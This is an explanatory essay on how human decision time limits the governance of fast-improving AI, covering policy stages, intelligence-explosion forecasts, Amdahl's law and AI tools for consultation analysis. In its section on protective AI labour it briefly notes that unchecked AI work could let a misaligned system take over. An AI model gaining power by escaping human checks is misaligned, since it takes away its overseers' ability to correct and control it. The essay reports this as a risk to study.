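# Human decision speed as a limit on AI-accelerated governance

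## How a policy proposal becomes a binding decision

Human decision speed is how fast people with public authority can read a proposal, debate it and make it binding. It has become a subject in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems can now produce research, forecasts and draft legal text in minutes, while legislators, ministers and diplomats still read at human speed and vote only when their institutions sit. Some writers on AI expect this mismatch to limit how well societies can govern the technology as it improves. Whether they are right depends on the steps between a proposal and a binding decision, and on how much AI can shorten them.

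### One order, followed through its stages

Political scientists usually describe the process as a "policy cycle". *The six supposed stages of ‘the policy cycle’* (Milan, 2014) quotes a list that Norman Vig and Michael Kraft published in 1984: agenda-setting, formulation, legitimation, implementation, evaluation, and revision or termination. The APS Academy (2022), the training body of the Australian Public Service, lists eight stages. The exact number matters little, and an invented case illustrates the process better than either list.

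Suppose testers at a government institute find that a widely used AI model will, with a little persuasion, help a user break into a power grid's control systems. An official proposes an order to suspend the model until its developer fixes the fault.

Analysis comes first. Officials, or an AI system working for them, establish what the model can do, who depends on it and what would stop working without it. They list the options (suspend it for everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, demand a fix by Friday, leave it alone) and predict the effects of each. According to CRIN's *Policy cycle*, a guide to how governments make policy, this work usually ends in a briefing paper for a minister or senior official.

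Drafting turns an option into text. The drafter has to specify whether the order covers copies already running on customers' own machines, whether hospitals get a grace period, and what evidence would end the suspension. Policy analysis means identifying options, predicting their effects and drafting text, but not choosing among the options. Drafting still involves some choice. A drafter who writes "fourteen days" for the hospitals has chosen the length of their grace period, and if nobody later notices the number, the drafter has in effect decided it.

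The period from here until the order takes legal effect is decision time, meaning the time people and institutions need to read, deliberate, bargain and complete the legally required steps. Reading means that the minister understands the paper well enough to defend the order in parliament and explain why the other options were rejected. Deliberation means weighing reasons together before a collective choice, and a meeting of any length counts only if there is a real chance of participants changing their minds. For example, the economy minister might arrive opposed to suspension but give way on hearing that attackers are already trying the technique. Or the security minister might give way instead, on learning that grid operators rely on the same model for their own defence.

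In bargaining, people can reach a deal without changing their opinions. The economy minister may still think the order is a mistake but accept it in exchange for compensation to the firms that lose the service. A foreign government that hosts the data centre may also want something in return.

The next step is formal adoption, which consists of a vote or signature, publication, and any legally required notice. The draft binds nobody until someone with authority takes this step. Profwork's *The Public Policy Cycle* lists laws, regulations and administrative orders among the forms the result can take. In the Australian process outlined by APS Academy (2023), the public service investigates and advises, central agencies examine the options, and Cabinet decides collectively.

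Adoption is also the stage at which a decision gains legitimacy, meaning that those bound by it have reason to accept it because of who made it and how. If an analyst emailed the suspension order to the developer, the developer could ignore it. But if a minister signed the same order under a statute passed by parliament, the developer would have reason to obey it even if its engineers thought it foolish, and so would the customers who lost their service. Better analysis might make the order wiser, but it could not by itself give the analyst's version the same legitimacy. Vig and Kraft call this stage "policy legitimation", a term that covers both winning support and enactment.

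Implementation and review involve both analysis and decisions. Cloud companies do neither when they switch off servers, but an official makes a decision when ruling on a hospital's request for an exemption, as does a judge hearing the developer's appeal. Review includes analysis of whether attacks fell and a new decision on whether to lift, amend or extend the suspension, which requires its own reading and bargaining.

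Real governments depart from this order. APS Academy tells its civil servants that they may skip or repeat stages, and gives the national budget as a case where tight deadlines force officials to merge stages or cut them short. Cabinet secrecy often rules out full consultation before the budget's release. Governments can therefore shorten decision time to some degree, and already do when they must. Analysis also informs deliberation, which in turn raises new questions for analysis. A minister halfway through an argument asks what happens if the order exempts hospitals, and everyone waits for the answer. A fast AI adviser shortens that wait a great deal, but does much less to shorten the argument that follows. The time the whole process takes varies enormously between an agency order and a treaty.

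### The intelligence explosion and the present pace

Decision time would be a mild concern if AI were improving slowly, but it becomes a serious one in an intelligence explosion. In such a period, AI does most AI research and so speeds up its own improvement, and technology in general speeds up after it. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design an even better one.

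MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the amount of AI work developers can get from given computing hardware grows about tenfold each year, and that the hardware available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these increase the research effort AI could supply about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI research effort rivals human research effort, the total grows at close to the AI rate instead of the human rate.

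MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take roughly a 600-fold rise in total research effort over the decade. The increase must be this large because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, which comes to about ten million-fold in a decade. Even after allowing for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

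AI's improvement of AI software can sustain itself without more hardware only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, many times over. If one generation of automated researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, the acceleration dies out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of an accelerating loop. Their conservative scenario leaves the loop out, so their forecast of a century of progress in a decade doesn't depend on it. The forecast assumes that AI will come to do almost all the thinking in research, which they expect within two decades and possibly well within one.

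The best public evidence on the present pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

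The underlying measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the jump, or other companies may tune their models more heavily to the benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous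 contributions to the most important parts of training a model. On that account, an intelligence explosion has not begun, though part of the feedback loop that would drive one is already operating.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

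Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour a doubling in the pace of AI capability growth would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, the whole acceleration has to come from algorithms, so their progress must more than double, to perhaps two to three times the old rate after allowing for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the standard economic model where output varies with the square root of each, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find once the easy ones are used up, which raises Cotra's very uncertain guess to about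 ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside their building. In this comparison, the minister with the suspension order has one day for every ten the researchers have.

These figures may not carry over to government, because they cover well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Most policy advice can't be graded this way. There is no answer key, for example, for whether to suspend a model that hospitals depend on. METR's doubling is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI policy advice is improving. It is more direct evidence of how fast the AI systems being governed are changing. The volume of advice can grow even if its quality doesn't, since an AI system can fill a minister's inbox in an afternoon.

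### The older pacing problem

Lawyers were worried about slow government before AI could draft memos. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the law professor Gary Marchant describes the "pacing problem", in which technology develops faster than governance and regulation, leaving some technologies under obsolete rules and others under none.

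A lack of knowledge makes this worse. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) connects the pacing problem to the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators struggle to foresee a technology's risks until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to regulate. The usual answer is anticipatory governance, which uses forecasting, scenario exercises and scanning for early signs of trouble in policy-making so that governments can act before it is too late. When Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI experts in 2024, the panel agreed that whether regulation stays useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included hardly anyone from industry, but the finding suggests that better foresight alone would not be enough.

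When technology changes faster than the law, officials have often had to wait to learn what is happening. Capable AI advisers can shorten that wait, but they may also produce advice faster than officials can consider it. By noon, a minister may have a risk assessment, six draft orders with legal opinions on each, and a forecast of how the developer will respond, all of it competent but most of it unread. Getting more foresight sooner is the older remedy, and AI can readily supply it. This should ease the Collingridge dilemma to the extent that the forecasts are right, but it also gives officials more to read. A government could therefore largely solve its shortage of knowledge while its shortage of decision time got worse.

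### What each remedy settles early

A government that expects to be short of time can settle part of a decision in advance. Three remedies do this. One settles what the decision will be, another settles how and when it will be made, and the third settles who will make it.

A pre-drafted option is a measure whose content is settled before it is needed, though someone must still adopt it by signature or vote. The suspension order, for example, is already on file, and its hospital clause was debated months ago. When the testers call, the minister checks that the order fits the situation and decides whether to use it. Preparing the order in advance saves most of the analysis and drafting, and some of the reading if the right people have already read the text.

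A pre-agreed procedure settles how and when people will make a choice but leaves the choice itself open. For example, Parliament might require a safety committee to meet within 48 hours of a particular test result for an AI model and vote on what to do. The test result is the trigger, the condition that starts the procedure. The statute could add a default rule, which takes effect automatically if the committee misses its deadline. If the default is suspension, the statute also settles part of the choice itself, because the model is suspended if the committee cannot agree in time.

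Through delegated emergency authority, a legislature authorizes particular officials in advance to act in an emergency without first seeking its approval. The head of an agency can then suspend an AI model the same evening on their own judgement. This shortens deliberation and bargaining because far fewer people have to agree. The legislature can limit the power with a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless it is renewed.

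A fully automatic rule settles all three in advance. If a law imposes a thirty-day suspension on any model that fails the grid-attack test, officials have nothing left to decide when a model fails. Lawmakers made those choices earlier, when they could not know which model would fail or how many hospitals would be using it. Real statutes can automate the decision to any lesser degree. For example, if a statute gives an agency head the power to suspend a model, supplies a template order, and requires action within a day of a specified trigger, the agency head only has to sign, and removing that step would make the rule fully automatic.

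## The argument that human decisions will set the pace

Governments would have little reason to settle decisions in advance if they could make them well when the time came. The argument that they often won't manage this runs as follows:

1. AI will greatly speed up technical change.
2. AI will speed up policy analysis as well.
3. Decision time will shrink much less.
4. Some choices that matter a great deal and are hard to reverse will arise, and pass, within that decision time.
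5. So governments will make those choices late or poorly unless they arrange something beforehand.

In the case of the power-grid fault, the minister could decide too late, by signing the order after attackers have used the model, or decide poorly, by signing it the same evening after reading only the summary and not knowing that it cuts off the hospitals. Officials can nearly always act sooner by reading less, so the doubt is whether they can act both quickly and well.

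The claim about policy analysis is a concession to optimists. According to the argument, there will be trouble even if officials already have the same AI tools as developers. Supplying those tools, the obvious remedy if AI helped only developers, would therefore not be enough.

### Asymmetric acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the case by imagining the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk a submarine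 captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people and their institutions mostly do not. If everything sped up by the same factor, including thought and speech, the same events would happen faster. They illustrate the asymmetry by keeping technology at its historical pace and slowing people down. Suppose the century from 1925 had brought all the same inventions, but everyone had been awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. A cabinet that spent every waking hour of a week on a crisis would have had less than 12 hours to deal with it.

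MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the view of Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course. This is one participant's judgement after the event, and he had reason to praise the group's work. But it is relevant because it concerns the decision itself, not just the comfort of the people making it.

The missile crisis is an imperfect model for the rest of the argument. Faster construction would have let Soviet crews finish the launch sites sooner, but Khrushchev would still have needed time to read Kennedy's letters and consult colleagues. A crisis moves at human speed when people on both sides set its pace. The comparison works better when something else sets the deadline, such as the spread of a dangerous technique or an opponent's automated weapons.

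Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written on the economics and ethics of ever faster computing, describes the problem as one of speed gaps. People can lose control of a process that moves too fast for them to follow, and those with fast systems gain an advantage over those without. Both problems could affect the minister, who has to follow what the model's users are doing and bargain with a developer whose staff may have better AI than the ministry has.

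MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very capable AI advisers to help governments a good deal, but they think human brains and institutional timetables will still slow decisions down. Politicians serve terms of several years, and replacing someone in a senior post can take months. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and they doubt that even superintelligent AI would necessarily shorten those negotiations much. This is a forecast, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

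The mismatch already causes trouble. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some current rules, for example, require extra risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's results without crossing that threshold, by giving it more computing time when it answers a question. The drafters may have read everything available and still chosen a measure that became less useful when the technology changed.

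### How much time faster analysis can save

Computer designers have a standard way to estimate what they gain by speeding up one part of a job. Gene Amdahl, an American computer architect, gave the reasoning in 1967. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time, and it becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The remaining fraction, 1 − *p*, takes as long as it ever did.

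Suppose a law takes 30 months to make, with 12 months of analysis and drafting and 18 months of decision time, so *p* is 0.4. If AI makes analysis and drafting 100 times faster, they take less than four days, and the whole process takes about 18.1 months, a speed-up of 1.66. Even if analysis and drafting were instant, the process would still take 18 months, so the speed-up can never exceed 1.67. Making them 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save about three more days.

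The minister would welcome those 12 months in an ordinary decade, but whether they are enough depends on how fast the world changes in the meantime. The table shows how many years' worth of change, at the old pace, happens before the law is ready.

| Pace of change | Without AI help (30 months) | With analysis 100 times faster (18.1 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |
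| 1.4 times faster | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 times faster | 5 years | 3 years |
| 10 times faster | 25 years | 15 years |
| 30 times faster | 75 years | 45 years |

The tenfold row corresponds to a century of progress in a decade. The last row uses the illustrative speed-up in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. That speed-up would bring a century's worth of new technologies in a few years. In both rows, the AI-assisted government falls much further behind than the old government did. If the world moved ten times faster, the AI-assisted government would have to finish the process in three months to keep the change during it to 2.5 years' worth at the old pace. Even if analysis took only days, decision time would have to fall from 18 months to less than three.

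If change speeds up by less than 1.66 times, the result is the opposite, and the government gains ground. METR's estimates for AI models fall on both sides of this threshold, at about 2 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers together, and neither measures technology as a whole. On the example's invented numbers, the argument doesn't yet clearly apply even to AI, and it becomes strong only if the acceleration grows well beyond what METR has found.

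The result also depends on the split, and real processes don't divide neatly into 12 months of analysis and 18 months of decisions. Ministers stop mid-argument to wait for an answer, so some decision time is really analysis. If six of the 18 months are such waiting, AI could cut the process to about 12.2 months, a speed-up of nearly 2.5. But Amdahl's formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same size, and AI may produce many more options and objections for people to read. Under the original split, 12 months of extra reading would cancel the whole gain.

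The formula also covers only one decision at a time. Suppose a committee used to face one major question every 30 months and now faces one every three months. If it takes them in turn and spends 18 months on each, about six new questions arrive for every one it settles. The committee can delegate or work on several questions at once, but the same members still have to understand the answers.

### When a late decision does lasting harm

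The argument requires some of the important choices to be hard to undo. Governments often act late and recover, or pass a weak law, find out what is wrong with it and pass a better one. If AI policy worked like that, a slow process would cause some avoidable harm before a correction. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the difficulty of undoing choices to be the main difference between an intelligence explosion and ordinary reform. They think learning by trial and error would be too slow.

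Some of their examples are remote from present politics and depend on large advances that may not come. A country with a temporary lead in technology could make that lead last by claiming resources in space. A legislature might grant votes to AI systems that it judged worthy of moral consideration, and a rule of one vote per copy would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. A small group could use AI to take control of a country. Better AI might later show how to restore the balance of power, but the same group would control that AI.

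A more familiar case is the release of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. Once many people have copies, neither the developer nor a government can recall them. A minister who reaches a decision a month after the release can still punish the developer or prepare hospitals, but can no longer keep the model out of circulation.

This example also shows a limit of the claim. Publication is irreversible, but the government can postpone it for a month and then allow it. People who would have used the model lose only that month of access. When one option is reversible, officials who are short of time can choose it and keep deliberating. The difficulty is greatest when waiting is also irreversible because rivals or attackers act in the meantime.

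In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares government to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. But he also thinks legislation often moves slowly for good reason, because governments have grave powers and should seldom use them in haste.

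Acting earlier would have had drawbacks too. In 2023 and 2024, according to Amodei, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then could easily have created pointless requirements and missed the main risks. Anthropic had the same trouble with its own voluntary safety policy. When it set requirements for future models in advance, those that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't covered.

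Anthropic first supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding tests and a government power to block unsafe models, and he worries that government action is at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but so would its competitors, and a company that can afford the testing may gain from them. The history in the essay is still a reason for caution about the argument's conclusion, because a government that arranges something beforehand may avoid being late but has to decide with less knowledge of what it will face.

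### Turning AI labour to protective work

Another response is to use AI itself against the dangers that AI-driven acceleration creates. Cotra proposes such a plan in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The plan begins when the public learns that AI has fully, or almost fully, automated AI research at a leading company. Progress expected to take ten or more years might then take a year or two, or even six months. Cotra imagines that the world might have 6, 12 or 18 months before AI becomes vastly superhuman.

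During that window, developers would move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protective work. Some AI systems would look for flaws in power grids and weapons systems so that engineers could fix them before attackers found them. Others would work on detecting new diseases and making medical countermeasures, or on checking that the next generation of AI does what people intend. Others would help people find the truth and negotiate compromises, which might also help them make decisions faster.

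The plan works only if the window lasts long enough for people to notice it and act, so it fails if AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within days. It also requires the available systems to be good at something besides AI research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra expects them to be weaker the further a task is from software engineering and machine learning, and says they may not do policy design well. Developers can train a model to write code by checking whether the code runs, but there is no comparable test for policy advice. This is a reason to doubt that AI will speed up good policy analysis by anything like 100 times.

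People also have to decide how far to trust the AI's work. Checking everything slows the work down, but Cotra warns that if people stop checking, they may hand a misaligned system (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) the power to take over. Cotra has some confidence that technical controls can get useful work out of early systems that people can't fully trust.

Even so, Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies didn't carry it out. A company with AI labour equal to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety, since any rival that kept all its AI on research could overtake it. A law might force the switch, but legislators would have to define safety research, and inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to recognise it.

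Moving that much labour is also a large human decision. At the time of the interview, Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and described how it approved grants. A junior employee persuades a manager, who persuades someone more senior, through two to four layers. Nobody would want a junior employee to commit a billion dollars to AI labour, and the organisation didn't yet have a process for a decision of that size, even though it was willing, had its own money and had no legislature to consult. The hypothetical lawmaking process above would take 18.1 months even with AI help, about six months longer than Cotra's default one-year window.

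For this reason Cotra would prefer companies to raise the share of AI labour they spend on safety in steps, well before the window opens, so that they don't have to change direction suddenly. Cotra would also like the world to spread the transition over 10 or 20 years.

### Human delay also slows AI's effects

Nearly everything so far treats human slowness as a limit on governments and assumes that the rest of society speeds up. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject that assumption. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI.

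Their case is strongest when considered alongside the table above. Hospitals, electricity companies and armies have committees, budgets and staff to retrain, just as ministries do. Suppose researchers make ten years' worth of discoveries in one year, but hospitals and firms can adopt only a little more than one year's worth. Patients and workers would then experience only a little more than one year of change, and lawmakers who govern the effects of discoveries rather than laboratory results would have nearly as much time as before.

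Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They want researchers to ask which parts of drug testing could safely go faster, and institutional reform is central to their programme. They disagree with the argument about decision time mainly on how urgent this reform is.

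Narayanan and Kapoor make this case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that new AI methods, the products developers build from them, and people's adoption of those products proceed on different timescales. Because most effects come with adoption, they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades.

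Their view also casts doubt on how fast research itself can go. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Policy advice is open-ended too, so the finding is evidence against a large speed-up in analysis as well as in technology. Cotra argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that work at AI companies can go only so fast as long as people have to manage, review and approve it, so extreme acceleration would require AI to take over most of those jobs as well.

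The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of very rapid AI progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters will set the pace, rather than the most cautious. It notes that hospitals were slow to adopt specialised software for predicting sepsis, which required contracts, installation and training, but that doctors began consulting ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals. In one study it cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. But asking a chatbot to look over a treatment plan is a long way from a century of medical progress, so the figure is better evidence of how fast AI spreads than of how much it changes medicine.

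The AI Futures Project's point about AI companies is harder to answer. An intelligence explosion needs rapid adoption only inside a few laboratories, which face little regulation and already use their own newest models. The project also counts politicians and the military among the adopters who matter most. If it is right, hospitals could remain slow to adopt AI for decades while the balance of military power changed in a few years.

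Approval rules help explain why the two sides choose such different examples. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator keeps harmful drugs off the market along with good ones. Amodei says drugs usually spend seven to eight years in the American or European approval system, and he expects a surge of AI-designed drugs to overload it. The main harm would be that patients go without treatments. But a developer can usually release an AI model without waiting for a regulator, so a slow government lets dangerous models through as well as useful ones. Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases, which would make AI more like medicine in this respect.

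### Dangers that need few adopters

Some harms don't depend on wide adoption. A criminal can use an AI model to break into a power grid without a procurement committee or staff training. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their prediction of slow economic effects therefore gives no assurance about misuse. Slow adoption may even make the outlook worse, because the defenders include schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which do have to go through that process.

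On misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a different argument, about whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders made good use of these tools because they had better access to their own systems, and software became safer. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, whether or not AI ever helps an attacker.

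Kapoor and Narayanan call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It answers part of the argument about decision time, since a hospital with well-protected computers is safer whichever model the attacker uses and whenever the attack comes. A minister doesn't have to understand each new model in time to stop it. But resilience also requires decisions. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to choose which hospitals to protect first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little of this so far, which they blame on veto points and procedural rules that have built up over decades, though a lack of political will may explain as much as a lack of time.

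They also estimate that openly available models trail the most capable ones by at most a few months. If so, restricting a dangerous model gives defenders only that much time. A government that began the 18.1-month process on the day the danger appeared would still be working on its law more than a year after attackers could download a similar model.

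## Reading and checking AI-written analysis

Someone has to read six competent draft orders before a minister can choose among them. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, and AI does not add hours to a minister's day.

### Why more advice can take longer to use

Suppose the minister has two hours for the power-grid case and reads a page in two minutes. A 20-page briefing takes 40 minutes to read, which leaves 80 minutes for questions and argument. Six such briefings would take four hours. Real documents can be much longer. Transformer's article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* mentions a draft law on advanced AI models that runs to nearly 270 pages. Reading it once at the minister's speed would take nearly nine hours.

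Extra analysis can leave a minister worse off even if it goes unread, because officials often can't ignore papers freely. If a memo on file warned that hospitals would lose their service, the opposition will ask why the minister ignored it, and a judge may ask too. American agencies must by law respond to significant public comments on a proposed rule. Even choosing which papers to skip requires some knowledge of what is in them.

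AI models can also give conflicting analyses of the same law. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, gave six commercial AI models the same prompt and asked them to score how strongly various laws served five policy goals. The models generally identified the same main goal for each law, but their scores differed widely. For the AI provisions of an American defence act, Gemini 3 Pro scored national security at 71.3 out of 100, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored it at 38.75. Newer models' scores may differ less, but an official who consults two models to save time and gets scores this far apart still has to read the law to judge which is more accurate.

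Someone also has to answer for the result. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on replacing water meters. A councillor had written it with ChatGPT and hadn't told the others before the vote. *AI-Generated Law*, an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, *Schneier on Security*, approves of the councillor's use of ChatGPT but not of the secrecy. The water meter ordinance carried little risk, but a minister can't defend the hospitals' 14 days in parliament by saying that the model suggested them.

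### What governments have measured

The UK government has published detailed tests of AI for sorting public responses to consultations, a slow part of policy work. It runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its tool, Consult, proposes a list of recurring themes, which officials edit. A language model then labels each response with the themes that apply, giving officials a count of how often each theme appears.

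Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the output, in place of weeks of manual sorting. If 22 hours was the total staff time, they had less than 1.6 seconds per response and can't have read them all.

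The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a more thorough check. The Incubator is the government unit that built Consult, so it was evaluating its own tool, but it published its methods in full. It had 125 people review Consult's labels on 87,738 responses to a consultation about disability benefits. In the main phase, one reviewer checked each response and left the labels unchanged 73% of the time. In an earlier phase, pairs of reviewers checked the same responses separately and ended up with identical labels 65% of the time.

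The Incubator also used an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when labels are missing or wrong. If a reviewer chooses themes A and C and Consult chooses only A, Consult finds half the right themes and adds no wrong ones. Its F1 score for that response is the harmonic mean of 0.5 and 1, or about 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, and the paired reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other. Corrections hardly changed the rankings of the common themes, which moved by half a place on average.

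Results vary with the subject. In *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) found an F1 score of 0.76 in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, again with almost the same ranking of themes.

The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70% of the total time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, which makes the job 2 to 3.3 times as fast. People still review the themes, write the report and manage the project, so Amdahl's limit applies here too.

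Dubai's ruler made a bolder promise in April 2025, when he announced that a new United Arab Emirates office would use AI to help write laws and speed up the process of issuing them by up to 70%. That figure was a forecast, not a measurement. If it means 70% less time, the work AI speeds up must have taken at least 70% of the process. If it means 1.7 times as fast, that share need only have been 41%, close to the 40% in the invented lawmaking example.

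Schneier on Security calls the emphasis on speed misguided because drafting rarely holds up a law, even where only a small group of monarchs has to agree. But drafting may take up a larger share of the time in a monarchy than in a parliament, because fewer people have to agree. Even if the Emirates cut the time by 70%, a parliament using the same software might save much less.

### How well people check what they are shown

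The Consult reviewers saw the tool's labels before they chose their own. Some of the 73% agreement may therefore come from reviewers accepting the tool's labels, an effect called anchoring.

The Department for Transport's results suggest that this effect may be large. Its AI tool scored 0.75 against labels from people who hadn't seen the tool's work, and 0.93 against labels from people who started with the tool's labels and corrected them. The two tests used different questions, so the gap isn't a clean measure of anchoring. People who label responses without AI help also make mistakes, and the department found that its tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. Still, 0.93 is a poor guide to how often the tool would match an independent reader.

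An annex to the Incubator's evaluation reports that Consult also labelled responses submitted through an outside campaign's website. When two people reviewed each response, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. In a later phase, when one person reviewed each response, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator describes this as a marked improvement. Officials may have improved the list of themes between the two phases, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a near doubling. The score would also rise if reviewers accepted more of the labels they were shown.

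Careful checking also takes a long time in total, even when each check is quick. The median check in the benefits consultation took 19 seconds. At that rate, the 70,738 checks in the main phase would take one full-time official about ten weeks. Checking all the water responses the same way would take about 264 hours instead of 22.

Officials can save most of that time by sampling. If 5% of responses mention a theme, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If only 1% mention it, the same chance requires a sample of 299. The Department for Transport uses its own model to decide how many responses staff should read to be about 95% confident of missing no main theme. The tool's themes can't anchor readers who write down their own before seeing them.

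Checking a sample of labels is enough when the result is a count, because a few wrong labels barely change it. But one bad sentence in a suspension order can cut off hospitals, and an official who reads 59 random sentences of a 1,000-sentence order has about a 6% chance of seeing it. Consult's good record on consultations is therefore little help to a minister deciding whether to sign an AI-written order unread.

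Officials may also check less as they come to trust the tools. When the UK Government published Consult's first live results in 2025, it said officials would always review both the themes and how the tool sorted responses into them. The Department for Transport now suggests making formal checks of the sorting optional for its own tool, so that staff can concentrate on the themes and the final report. That is sensible when the sorting is used to count responses, but officials could easily come to treat checks on drafts and legal advice as optional too.

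### Tools that predict and score policies

Predicting what a policy will do is harder than sorting comments about it. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability using 1,233 laws, orders and other documents on AI policy. A model must predict whether a proposal will pass, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each one. The researchers scored the predictions against official records and labels that people assigned from cited evidence.

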